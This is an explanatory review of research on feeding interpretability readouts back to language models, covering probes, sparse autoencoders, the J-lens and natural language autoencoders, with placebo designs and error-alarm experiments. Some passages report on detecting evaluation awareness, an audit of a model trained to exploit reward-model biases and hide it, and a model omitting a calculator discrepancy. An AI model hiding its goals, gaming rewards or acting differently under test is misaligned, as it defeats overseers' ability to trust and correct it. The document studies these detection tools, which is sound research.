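# Feeding interpretability readouts back to a language model: correction, steering and the effect of false readouts

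## What a readout is and how it can reach the model

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, researchers have built tools that turn the network's internal activity into something a person can read, such as a score, a list of words or a few sentences. This output is called a readout. Normally only a researcher or an auditor sees it, but an engineer can also feed it back to the model, in the hope that the model will correct a mistake it would otherwise miss.

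The hope has some basis, because models represent things internally that never appear in their answers. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave a model two versions of a small puzzle, one of which contradicted itself. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, but the readout for the contradictory version included "contradiction between the statements". Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports a simpler case in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). When Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, a readout of its activity contains the word "ERROR".

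Suppose a user has asked what this code does, and Claude is about to describe it as though it worked. Would the answer improve if Claude received the word "ERROR" back? This continuation is hypothetical, but it is convenient to use as an example for each tool and each way of returning its output.

### Activations, and four tools for reading them

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one long list of numbers per token, called the activation. Researchers also use the term residual stream for this list as it passes through the stack, where each layer reads from it and adds to it. At the start of the stack, the list encodes little more than which token it belongs to. At the end, a fixed matrix $W_U$ (the unembedding matrix) converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and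 the model picks its next token from those scores. Any information the model has computed about the bug must be encoded in the lists in between.

The cheapest way to look for it is a probe. A researcher collects activations from a few thousand programs, labels each program as buggy or sound, and fits a small classifier, often just a weighted sum:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight for each number in it, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The probe turns each activation into one score, such as 0.9 for "this code contains a bug". The fitting procedure adjusts the weights only to match the labels, so a probe covers only the property that someone labelled. It may instead have learned to detect something that merely accompanies bugs in the training programs, such as untidy formatting. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce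 and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe can recover information that the model encodes but does not use.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained, without labels, to rebuild an activation accurately from a few active features. It converts the activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from the rest. A reader gets a handful of numbered features with their strengths, and can't interpret them until somebody names the features.

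The naming is a source of error. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) tested feature names from an SAE with 65,536 features on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. A language model saw passages on which a feature was active and passages on which it was not, and proposed a name. A second language model, given only the name, then had to identify which of a set of new passages the feature was active on. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 (about 16 per cent) passed. Passing required a Matthews correlation of at least 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That threshold is fairly high, but a plausible name is clearly not enough to establish what a feature responds to. A feature called "mistake in code" may be active on the buggy program for some other reason.

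The "ERROR" readout came from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues compute the J-lens from the model itself, without training. A nudge to one activation, at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer activation at that position and every later one. If the nudge is small enough, the shift is proportional to it. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how much each number in the final-layer activation changes per unit of change in each number at layer $\ell$.

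In a single text, that table mixes the model's general tendency to voice a concept with whatever this particular text happens to do with it. The remedy is averaging, over positions and over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer, which anyone can then apply to a new activation $h_\ell$:

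$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The readout multiplies the activation by $J_\ell$, the activation's average effect on the final layer, and rescales the result as the model would (norm). It then uses the model's unembedding matrix to convert the result into a score for every token, and turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one (softmax). Sorting the tokens by these numbers produces the list. An older tool, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by $J_\ell$ and treats a middle-layer activation as if it were a final-layer one, which works tolerably in late layers but badly in earlier ones.

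A J-lens list has limits that matter for feedback. In roughly the first third of the layers, it is mostly noise. It can name only concepts that fit in a single token. Where a model should be inferring "black hole", Gong and colleagues found that the J-lens returned the fragment "black", in eighth place. The list also has no grammar, so "ERROR" doesn't show which line is at fault, or even whether the word refers to a fault rather than an error message that the program prints.

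A natural language autoencoder (NLA) returns whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation, slotted into a fixed prompt where a token would normally go, and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only that description and has to produce the activation again. After a warm-up on ordinary text summaries, the pair trains to minimise

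$$\| h - \text{AR}(z) \|^2$$

where $z$ is the verbalizer's description and AR the reconstructor. The verbalizer earns more reward the closer the rebuilt activation comes to the original. The finished pairs recovered between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance in the activations.

For the buggy program, an NLA might produce "a Python function whose loop stops one step early". If true, that would be far more useful than "ERROR". But the training objective rewards a sentence only for helping the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that they are more reliable on themes than on details.

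### Three routes back to the model

The most direct way to give a model a readout is to add a line of text to its context, for example "An interpretability tool applied to your activations returned: ERROR". The model processes this line like any other text. The readout can also be a number. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model outputs the same fixed sentence on every turn and receives only a score, computed from its activations, which it is supposed to raise. Text works with any interpretability tool, and with models whose weights the engineer can't access. A drawback is that the model may respond to the line's tone, its apparent authority, or just the fact that someone inserted it.

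A change to the activations avoids the wording altogether. In steering, the engineer adds a pattern to an activation while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ could be the J-lens direction for "ERROR" and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A swap exchanges the strengths of two such directions and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" part of the way up the stack, and exchanging it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with a hidden middle step of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

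Sentences can travel this way too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an NLA description of a half-written couplet, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with the related words, rebuilt an activation from each version and steered with the difference. The planned rhyme changed about half the time. (When an experimenter plants a known concept in order to see what the model reports or does, the technique is concept injection.)

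A concept can't always be steered where it can be read. In one experiment in *MicroLens* (2026), the model answers a question about Dallas by way of Texas. "Texas" is readable at the word "Dallas", and swapping it there redirects the answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time. It is just as readable at the last token of the question, but past a certain layer, swapping it there almost never has any effect. So "ERROR" might be clearly readable at a position where strengthening it would do nothing.

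A readout can also reach the model through training. An engineer turns the readout into a reward, for instance by lowering an answer's score whenever a probe detects a bug that the answer doesn't mention, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a similar method. Its training data are pairs of better and worse explanations, ranked using measured SAE activations, and training raises the probability of the better one. However, the model being trained is one that explains features, not the model whose behaviour the features describe. Text and steering can form a live feedback channel, in which readouts reach the model while it works and change what it does next, whereas a reward changes the weights during training, before anyone asks about the code.

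### When feedback can help

By any route, feedback is useful only if the readout is right and the model uses its content.

To be right, a readout should match the activation, and the activation should match the world. Claude could well represent "ERROR" while reading sound code. An accurate readout would then return the model's own mistake to it as if it were an authoritative measurement.

The condition about use is less obvious, because the information came from the model in the first place. If "ERROR" already shapes the answer, returning it adds nothing. Returning a readout can help only when the model holds information that it isn't using for the task. Gurnee and colleagues found such a case when they showed Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-lens terms. Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered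 Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been about equally visible in the readouts for every task, so nobody could have told from the readouts alone which tasks depended on it.

### Separating content from format

If accuracy goes up when the engineer returns readouts as text, the model may not have used the information in them. A line about an internal monitor could make a model check its work more carefully, or treat its first answer as probably wrong, whatever words follow. A readout's content effect is the change caused by the information in it, and its format effect is the change caused by its presence, wording or apparent source. A before-and-after comparison measures only the two effects combined.

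Separating them requires at least two more conditions. A mismatched readout has the right form but comes from another input, so it acts as a placebo. A contradicting readout gives the opposite of what the tool found. This table uses invented figures for a hypothetical model that has to judge whether each of 100 programs works.

| Condition | Readout shown with a buggy program | Correct out of 100 (invented) |
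|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 60 |
| Mismatched | "sonnet, rhyme", taken from a poem | 66 |
| True | "ERROR" | 70 |
| Contradicting | "CORRECT" | 52 |

True readouts raise the score by 70 − 60 = 10. A placebo readout about a poem raises it by 66 − 60 = 6, which is the format effect, and the remaining 70 − 66 = 4 is the content effect. Contradicting readouts lower the score by 60 − 52 = 8 relative to no readout, or by 66 − 52 = 14 relative to the placebo, so an experimenter should state which baseline applies. The contradicting condition can also reveal that the model follows readouts on programs it would have judged correctly anyway, where a true readout cannot raise the score but a false one can lower it.

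A content effect of 4 points would be hard to establish. With 100 separate programs in each condition, the difference between 66 and 70 has a standard error of about 6.6 points. Excluding zero from a 95 per cent interval around that difference would take slightly more than a thousand programs per condition, though running the same programs through every condition usually reduces the number needed.

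The placebo can also bias the estimate of the content effect. Suppose half the programs are buggy and the experimenter shuffles the readouts among all of them. About half the buggy programs still receive "ERROR", which is true, so the comparison understates the content effect. The rest receive a sound program's readout, which is misleading and pushes the estimate the other way. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar problem with small agents that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. The placebo there was the failure of a different call, but the two calls shared most of their tokens, so the placebo produced part of the effect it was supposed to exclude.

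A useful fifth condition is therefore an alert that reports no finding, such as "An internal monitor has examined this program", shown with both buggy and correct programs. If this alert brought the invented score to 69, the presence of a message would account for 9 points, the irrelevant words about poetry would have lowered the score by 3, and the word "ERROR" would have raised it by only 1.

Few published experiments include every condition, but Shen's study comes fairly close. It asked language models to predict from a medical trial's written plan whether the trial would finish or stop early. The readouts were named SAE concepts, each with the direction and strength of its link to the outcome in past trials. They raised deepseek-v4-flash's balanced accuracy from 61.0 to 71.2, where 50 is chance. Inverting every direction lowered its accuracy to 18.2 points below the unaided level. Telling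 the model to revise without giving it any evidence changed its accuracy by 0.3 points. The stronger GPT-5.6-terra also gained from true evidence but was harder to mislead. When it revised its draft against inverted evidence, it scored 63.7, compared with 62.9 unaided. In the same setting, deepseek-v4-flash lost 8.1 points.

That is good evidence that models can use the content of a text built on readouts, but weaker evidence about feedback in the sense used here. The study had no mismatched condition, and the activations came from Llama, not from the model that received the text. The text also included statistics from thousands of past trials that the receiving model could not see. When Shen supplied the names and descriptions of the detected concepts without those statistics, average accuracy over five prediction tasks fell by 0.7 points, whereas the full evidence raised it by 10.6 points.

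## Tests of whether readouts are true

Suppose Claude is about to describe the buggy program, and an engineer feeds back the NLA sentence "a Python function whose loop stops one step early". This could mislead Claude in three ways. The verbalizer may have invented the detail about the loop or repeated something in the prompt. Claude's activation may encode the faulty loop, but that information may not affect the answer. Or the sentence may be accurate, but a program that condenses readouts into alerts may turn it into "the model is hiding a bug".

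Comparing the sentence with the code would show whether the loop was invented, but not whether Claude's answer depends on it. Testing that requires changing the activations or the prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

### Descriptions that come from the prompt or the verbalizer

A verbalizer is a language model with general knowledge, so a correct description doesn't prove that the information came from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts one activation from the target model into a language model whose prompt asks for a description. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations for a whole passage into a model trained to answer questions about such activations.

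A common test of these methods asks for facts connected with the passage, such as the currency of a country it mentions. Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer only the passage and the question, without the activations. Across six kinds of fact, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 64 per cent correct from the text alone, compared with 64 per cent for LIT and 38 per cent for Patchscopes. With Ministral-8B, the text alone did better than either method. With Llama, LIT still beat the text alone on two of the six tasks, both about athletes, so the activations may have helped there.

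The activations could also serve as a copy of the prompt. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the original text from one layer's activations, then asked an ordinary Llama the same questions about the reconstruction. Llama matched or beat LIT on four tasks and did worse on the same two tasks about athletes.

Testing whether a readout contains information beyond the prompt requires facts that only the target model has learned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people. When the biographies followed the associations that a name suggests, LIT gave the right country of origin 72 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3 per cent when the experimenters shuffled the attributes among the people, and to zero when they made up the attributes as well as the names. With activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, the verbalizer's answers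 matched the original biographies better than the shuffled ones, so they were apparently based on the names.

The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. Here the verbalizer had learned about the fictional people and the target had not, so a faithful description should contain none of their attributes. LIT still gave the "right" attribute 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute, compared with 15 to 33 per cent when both models had learned about such people. Some of these matches could be due to chance, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

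I don't think the zero score settles whether LIT can read knowledge from activations, however.

 

In a version of the experiment with more people and fewer possible attributes, a linear probe trained on the target's activations recovered the attributes only 18 to 38 per cent of the time. The activations may have contained little accessible information about the attributes, in which case even a perfect verbalizer would have scored low.

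NLAs differ from both methods. An NLA describes one activation at a time, and its verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so the two models have much the same knowledge. This makes it harder to detect when a description draws on the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than the activation, but no less likely to happen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all of their quantitative accuracy tests, which they use mainly to compare NLAs with one another.

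An informal experiment outside Anthropic supplies some of the missing evidence. The experimenter injected the activation patterns of 24 concepts, such as elephants and secrecy, into Llama-3.3-70B, and an NLA that Anthropic had released named all 24. Random patterns produced no such reports. When the experimenter falsely told the NLA that the pattern for "France" stood for "ocean", it still described France. In another control, the text was the same with and without the injection. At low injection strength, the NLA named the concept in 46 per cent of trials with an injection and in none without, so the text can't have been the source. The NLA also made up some details, including references to Batman. The test was small, and a planted concept is probably easier to read than whatever Claude computes about a loop.

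### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from NLA descriptions and compare them with the input text. They found that the descriptions were more reliable on themes than on details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA's description included the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a plausible source that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were similarly related to the text.

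Training might seem to discourage such inventions, since they ought to make the activation harder to rebuild. The usual score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\| h - \text{AR}(z) \|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\| h - \bar{h} \|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Like the training objective, this score ignores whether the description $z$ is true. Even in the finished NLAs, 20 to 40 per cent of the variance is still missing, and a detail such as which line contains the bug could account for far less than that.

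An invented detail can even improve the score, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the true detail contributes a vector $d$ to the activation. A description that leaves it out produces a squared error of $\|d\|^2$. A description with a false detail makes the reconstructor add some other vector $d'$. If $d'$ has the same length as $d$, and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, the error becomes

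$$\| d - d' \|^2 = 2(1 - c)\,\|d\|^2$$

A wrong detail that is unrelated to the true one ($c = 0$) produces twice the error of leaving the detail out, while a closely related one ($c = 0.8$) produces only 0.4 times that error. Whenever $c$ exceeds 0.5, a wrong detail earns more reward than no detail. A verbalizer that can identify the dynasty but not the source can therefore earn more reward by naming a likely source than by leaving it out.

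Real reconstructors are not this simple, but the measurements fit the pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims. In individual texts, these differences were too noisy to make reconstruction error a reliable check on a single claim. During training, reconstruction improved while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

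In principle, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code. Some early runs that skipped the warm-up on text summaries did drift into garbled text while their FVE rose. The finished NLAs show little sign of this, since paraphrasing their descriptions, shuffling the points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly. The reconstructor evidently relies on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions, but the descriptions can still be false.

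A more practical check is whether a claim recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims are more likely to be true. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so checking ten positions requires generating about 5,000 tokens before the model receives any feedback. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could test this rule only on claims about the input text. Nobody has established how well it works for claims about what a model has inferred or intends.

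### Information that does not drive the answer

A readout can describe an activation correctly and still mislead readers about why the model answered as it did. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements using one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model, which was instructed to answer incorrectly. The probe's AUROC was 0.98, so it would rank a random true statement above a random false one 98 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

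An SAE split the activations into 16,384 features, which Tiwari and colleagues ranked in two ways. One ranking measured how closely a feature's direction matched the probe's weights. The other measured how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both lists. The experimenters then subtracted selected features from the activation and let the model continue:

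$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of features to remove, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction. The table gives the share of answers that flipped between "True" and "False".

| Features removed | Main test | Average of five repeats | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings (shared) | 13–27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
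| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The range of 13 to 27 per cent covers sets of 16 to 54 shared features. The order is the same in every column, but the gap between shared and probe-only features is much smaller on held-out statements than in the headline figures. By contrast, the probe's own score shifted about five times as much when the experimenters removed probe-only features as when they removed shared ones. A large change in a readout can therefore accompany a small change in behaviour.

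Removing the probe's whole direction still flipped 18 per cent of the model's answers, and 16 features, chosen partly by how strongly each was active, were enough to flip nearly as many. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the flips did not make the model honest. These results come from one probe on one layer of one model, so the percentages may not carry over to other readouts.

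Feedback helps only when the model holds information that it isn't using, so a readout of an unused signal can still be useful for correction. But presenting that readout as the reason for the model's answer is misleading.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested whether NLAs report such reasons. Two open models answered each opinion question twice, once with a neutral prompt and once under some influence, such as a user's stated preference or a claim that most people chose option C. Sood counted a trial as swayed if the answer moved to the suggested option, then trained a simple classifier on the words in the NLA descriptions to recover what had happened.

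On a set of international survey questions, the descriptions revealed the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. They also revealed which option the influence favoured, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.92 in the cases Sood could measure. They were much worse at revealing whether the influence had changed the answer, with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.60. On a second dataset, that AUROC was 0.83 to 0.92, but the dataset had only 32 distinct claims, and similar wording across trials may have made the task easier.

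The activations held more information than the descriptions. In one survey condition, a linear probe using a single activation dimension reached 0.765, compared with 0.577 for the text. Sood also added a sentence to each description stating whether the influence had swayed the model. The reconstructor did no better with the true sentence than with its negation. This suggests that NLA training does not reward the verbalizer for mentioning the influence's effect, however clearly the activation encodes it. Sood examined only two fairly small NLAs, and a classifier based on words and word pairs would miss a subtler statement of cause.

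### Correct signals with wrong labels

Someone usually has to interpret a readout before it becomes a message such as "bug detected", and that interpretation can be wrong. Shen found that most SAE feature names failed a prediction test. Tiwari and colleagues cite other errors, including accurate probes that responded to the format of a task and supposed reasoning features that responded to particular words. A probe for wrong answers could also be responding to format or wording.

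Anthropic's attempt to detect evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, shows the difficulty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript, and a grading program marked the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test. It marked two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations. The descriptions were probably right that Claude was, in some sense, thinking about evaluations, but the label implied that Claude thought it was being evaluated.

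The grader was fairly good, agreeing with the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 hand-graded descriptions. But small error rates matter because one flagged description is enough to flag a whole transcript. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 per cent of descriptions, independently, it would flag $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39 per cent, of transcripts with 50 descriptions each. The two false alarms in 50 transcripts suggest a much lower rate here, but an engineer who turned every flag into a live message would still need to know that rate.

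There is also evidence that this label tracks something real. Measured awareness rose when the researchers steered Claude towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic also tended to lower measured awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons, because a score of 20 per cent doesn't mean Claude believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

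The point at which a signal appears can change how it should be interpreted. In another case from the same audit, Claude Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer, not before. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. An automatic "deception detected" alert would lose that distinction, and feeding the alert back might push Claude to replace its correct answer with the calculator's wrong one.

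A judge can also miss something that is in a readout. Sood planted an unusual word in every description from a swayed trial and in no others, then asked a language model judge to pick out the swayed trials. The judge could have scored perfectly by detecting the word, but it failed to. A judge's failure to find anything in a readout is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there.

### Predicting behaviour and finding hidden goals

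Even an accurate readout may add nothing to what a reader could work out from the conversation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* with CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misreported the range of a function with parameters called `max` and `min` in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters `a` and `b` reduced this to 1 in 30.

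Experiments like this supply questions with known answers. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had moved it by 15 points or less. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

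No predictor with a tool beat the one that had only the transcript. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but the results did not improve.

The predictors did use the readouts. Karvonen and colleagues explain in a summary on Anthropic's website that, for the `max` and `min` function, the NLA described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor see that the names caused the behaviour. Elsewhere, readouts omitted the relevant information or misled the predictor, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The NLA output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims. This fits Sood's result, and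 it matters for feedback because a model correcting its own answer, like the predictor, has already read the transcript.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether language models have privileged access, meaning information about their own internal state that someone reading the same text lacks. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the results of prompt edits, both their own and each other's. Each model's behaviour was as predictable to the other model as to itself. The test didn't involve readouts, but it gives no reason to expect a model to be especially good at interpreting readouts of its own activations.

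NLAs look more useful in an auditing experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used to train chatbots, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned of these biases from documents about a fictitious Oxford study. An auditing agent had to discover the model's motive, and agents with an NLA sometimes did so without access to the training data. According to Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, Anthropic reported that agents succeeded in under 3 per cent of trials without NLAs and in 12 to 15 per cent with them.

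So most audits still failed, and the advantage depended on the setup. When agents could search the documents used in the target's initial training, they found the fictitious study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks that agents found. Readouts from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general idea of exploiting a reward model.

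The two tasks require different information. An auditor looking for a hidden goal benefits from any suspicious concept that the conversation doesn't explain. If a request for an omelette recipe produces a description about reward-model bias, that is a strong lead, even if the rest of the description is wrong. In CHIVE, the possible cause is normally already visible, so a list of the concepts present does little to help the predictor decide whether it had an effect.

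The auditing result also does not show where the information came from. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its weights contained knowledge of the fictitious study. A description that mentioned the study might have drawn on those weights as well as on the activation. The distinction doesn't matter for auditing, because either source exposes what the target has learned. But a model revising a particular answer needs information about what influenced that answer, and the verbalizer's background knowledge could easily mislead it.

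Leads may also be easier to find without readouts than the published successes suggest. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed four case studies from the NLA paper, including one in which Claude answered English prompts in Russian because of faulty training data. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA descriptions may still have been true, but few case studies include this comparison, so it is often unclear how much the readout contributed. Karvonen and colleagues add that their test covers fairly simple behaviours whose causes anyone can check by editing the prompt, whereas Anthropic mostly uses these tools where no such check exists. They recommend treating causal claims based on readouts as suggestive until an intervention confirms them.

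## Experiments that tell the model its answer looks wrong

Explaining a model's error from its activations is hard, so several groups have tried telling the model only that its answer is probably wrong.

Suppose Claude has just described the buggy program as though it worked. A separate monitoring script takes Claude's activation at a fixed position, such as the last token of the answer, and uses a probe to convert it into an estimated probability of error, $p$. If $p$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the script adds a message to Claude's context, such as "That looks wrong. Try again:", and Claude's second answer replaces the first. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer. Lowering the threshold flags more errors, but also more correct answers.

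An alarm gives the model both a second try and information about its first answer. If the second try alone raises accuracy, the outside program is using the readout, but the model may not be.

### A correct readout and a wrong answer

The method assumes that activations can contain evidence against the model's answer. One experimenter found a clear case in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that takes images as well as text. The model was shown 39 photographs without a lamp and asked "Is there a lamp in this image?", and it answered yes every time. The experimenter then applied the J-lens at the positions that hold the image and ranked the model's 32,000 tokens. Objects in the photograph had a median rank of 16, and "lamp" had a median rank of 111. Absent objects that the question didn't mention had a median rank of 430, so the question had made "lamp" more prominent, but still much less prominent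 than objects in the photograph.

LLaVA could use this evidence when it was instead asked which of two things, such as a lamp or a dog, was in the image. It answered correctly in 77 of 78 trials, counting "Dalmatian" as a correct answer for "dog".

The experimenter didn't return the ranks to the model. An alarm based on them would probably work, but it would give away the answer, since a model told that its "yes" is wrong only has to switch to "no". LLaVA also answered yes to all 39 photographs that did contain a lamp, so only the probe would be distinguishing photographs with a lamp from those without one. Rewording the question fixed the problem without any readout, so an alarm would have to do better than rewording.

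### When an alarm raises accuracy

Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right to begin with. The alarm flags a share $h$ of the wrong answers and a share $f$ of the right ones. After the message, the model fixes a share $c$ of the flagged errors and spoils a share $d$ of the flagged right answers. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,h\,c - a\,f\,d$$

In an example with 1,000 answers, $a = 0.8$, $h = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, the alarm flags 160 of the 200 wrong answers and 80 of the 800 right ones. With $c = 0.118$, the model fixes about 19 of the flagged errors. If it keeps all 80 flagged right answers ($d = 0$), accuracy rises by 1.9 points. If it changes 30 per cent of them to wrong answers ($d = 0.3$), it loses 24 right answers and accuracy falls by 0.5 points. Only the value of $c$ comes from an experiment; the other inputs are invented.

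Alarms raise accuracy when the share of them that are correct exceeds $d/(c+d)$. With $c = 0.118$ and $d = 0.3$, that threshold is 72 per cent, but only 67 per cent of alarms in the example are correct. The same probe would do worse with a more accurate model, because there would be fewer errors to find. If $a$ were 0.95, about 30 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

### Flagged sums

The value 0.118 comes from *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025), which tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on word problems that require only addition. The model wrote each step as an equation. A probe, a small neural network trained only on isolated three-digit sums, used the activation at the equals sign to estimate whether the sum would be wrong.

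Out of 685 steps, the probe flagged 178 wrong sums and 22 right ones. After each flagged step, the experimenters added a message and the equation up to its equals sign, and the model filled in a new sum. They tried five messages:

| Message | Errors fixed, of 178 | Right sums kept, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" | 21 (11.8%) | 22 |
| "That step looks incorrect. Let's re-do just this step:" | 21 (11.8%) | 22 |
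| "The calculation in this step is incorrect. Let's recalculate:" | 18 (10.1%) | 22 |
| "That's definitely wrong. The correct calculation should be:" | 16 (9.0%) | 21 |
| "I made an error in adding these numbers", with a promise to work step by step | 11 (6.2%) | 22 |

Stronger wording didn't help. When told its answer was "definitely wrong", the model fixed five fewer errors than when told it "looks suspicious", and it changed one correct sum to a wrong one. A difference of five in 178 could easily be chance, so the emphasis probably made little difference.

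With the best messages, the gain was 21 steps in 685, or about 3 points. But about half the sampled steps were wrong, whereas 94.1 per cent of the model's properly formatted steps are normally right. Suppose exactly half the sampled steps were wrong and the probe works equally well on ordinary output. Then $h$ is about 0.52 and $f$ about 0.064, and ordinary output would produce two false alarms for every correct one. The gain would shrink to 0.4 points even if the model never changed a right answer to a wrong one, and it would disappear if the model did so on more than 6 per cent of the right steps that were flagged. The model kept all 22 of the right answers flagged in the sample, which is encouraging, but the true rate of such changes could still be as high as 13 per cent.

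The study also has no condition in which the model redoes a sum without being told it was wrong, so the fixes may be due more to the second try than to the verdict. Sun and colleagues never told the model the hundreds digit of the correct sum, the most useful information in the activations, though other probes could decode it with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy in the best layers.

### Flagged solutions

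Results on longer problems were much less hopeful. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on competition mathematics. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering (chain of thought). For the 3B model, a probe separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's own confidence ratings barely distinguished the two, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

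The message for the second try was "Review your solution carefully. If you find any errors, correct them", followed by an instruction on how to format the answer.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 60% | 70% |
| Review every answer | 57% | 67% |
| Probe chooses between two answers | 60% | 70% |
| Review only the answers that are really wrong | 61% | 71% |

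Yuan and colleagues say that the probe flags likely errors for revision, and report that retrying lowered accuracy by 3 points. However, their table gives that loss for reviewing every answer, and has no row for reviewing only the answers that the probe flagged. In the last row, perfectly accurate alarms raised accuracy by 1 point. The effect of the probe's real alarms would presumably have been between these two results.

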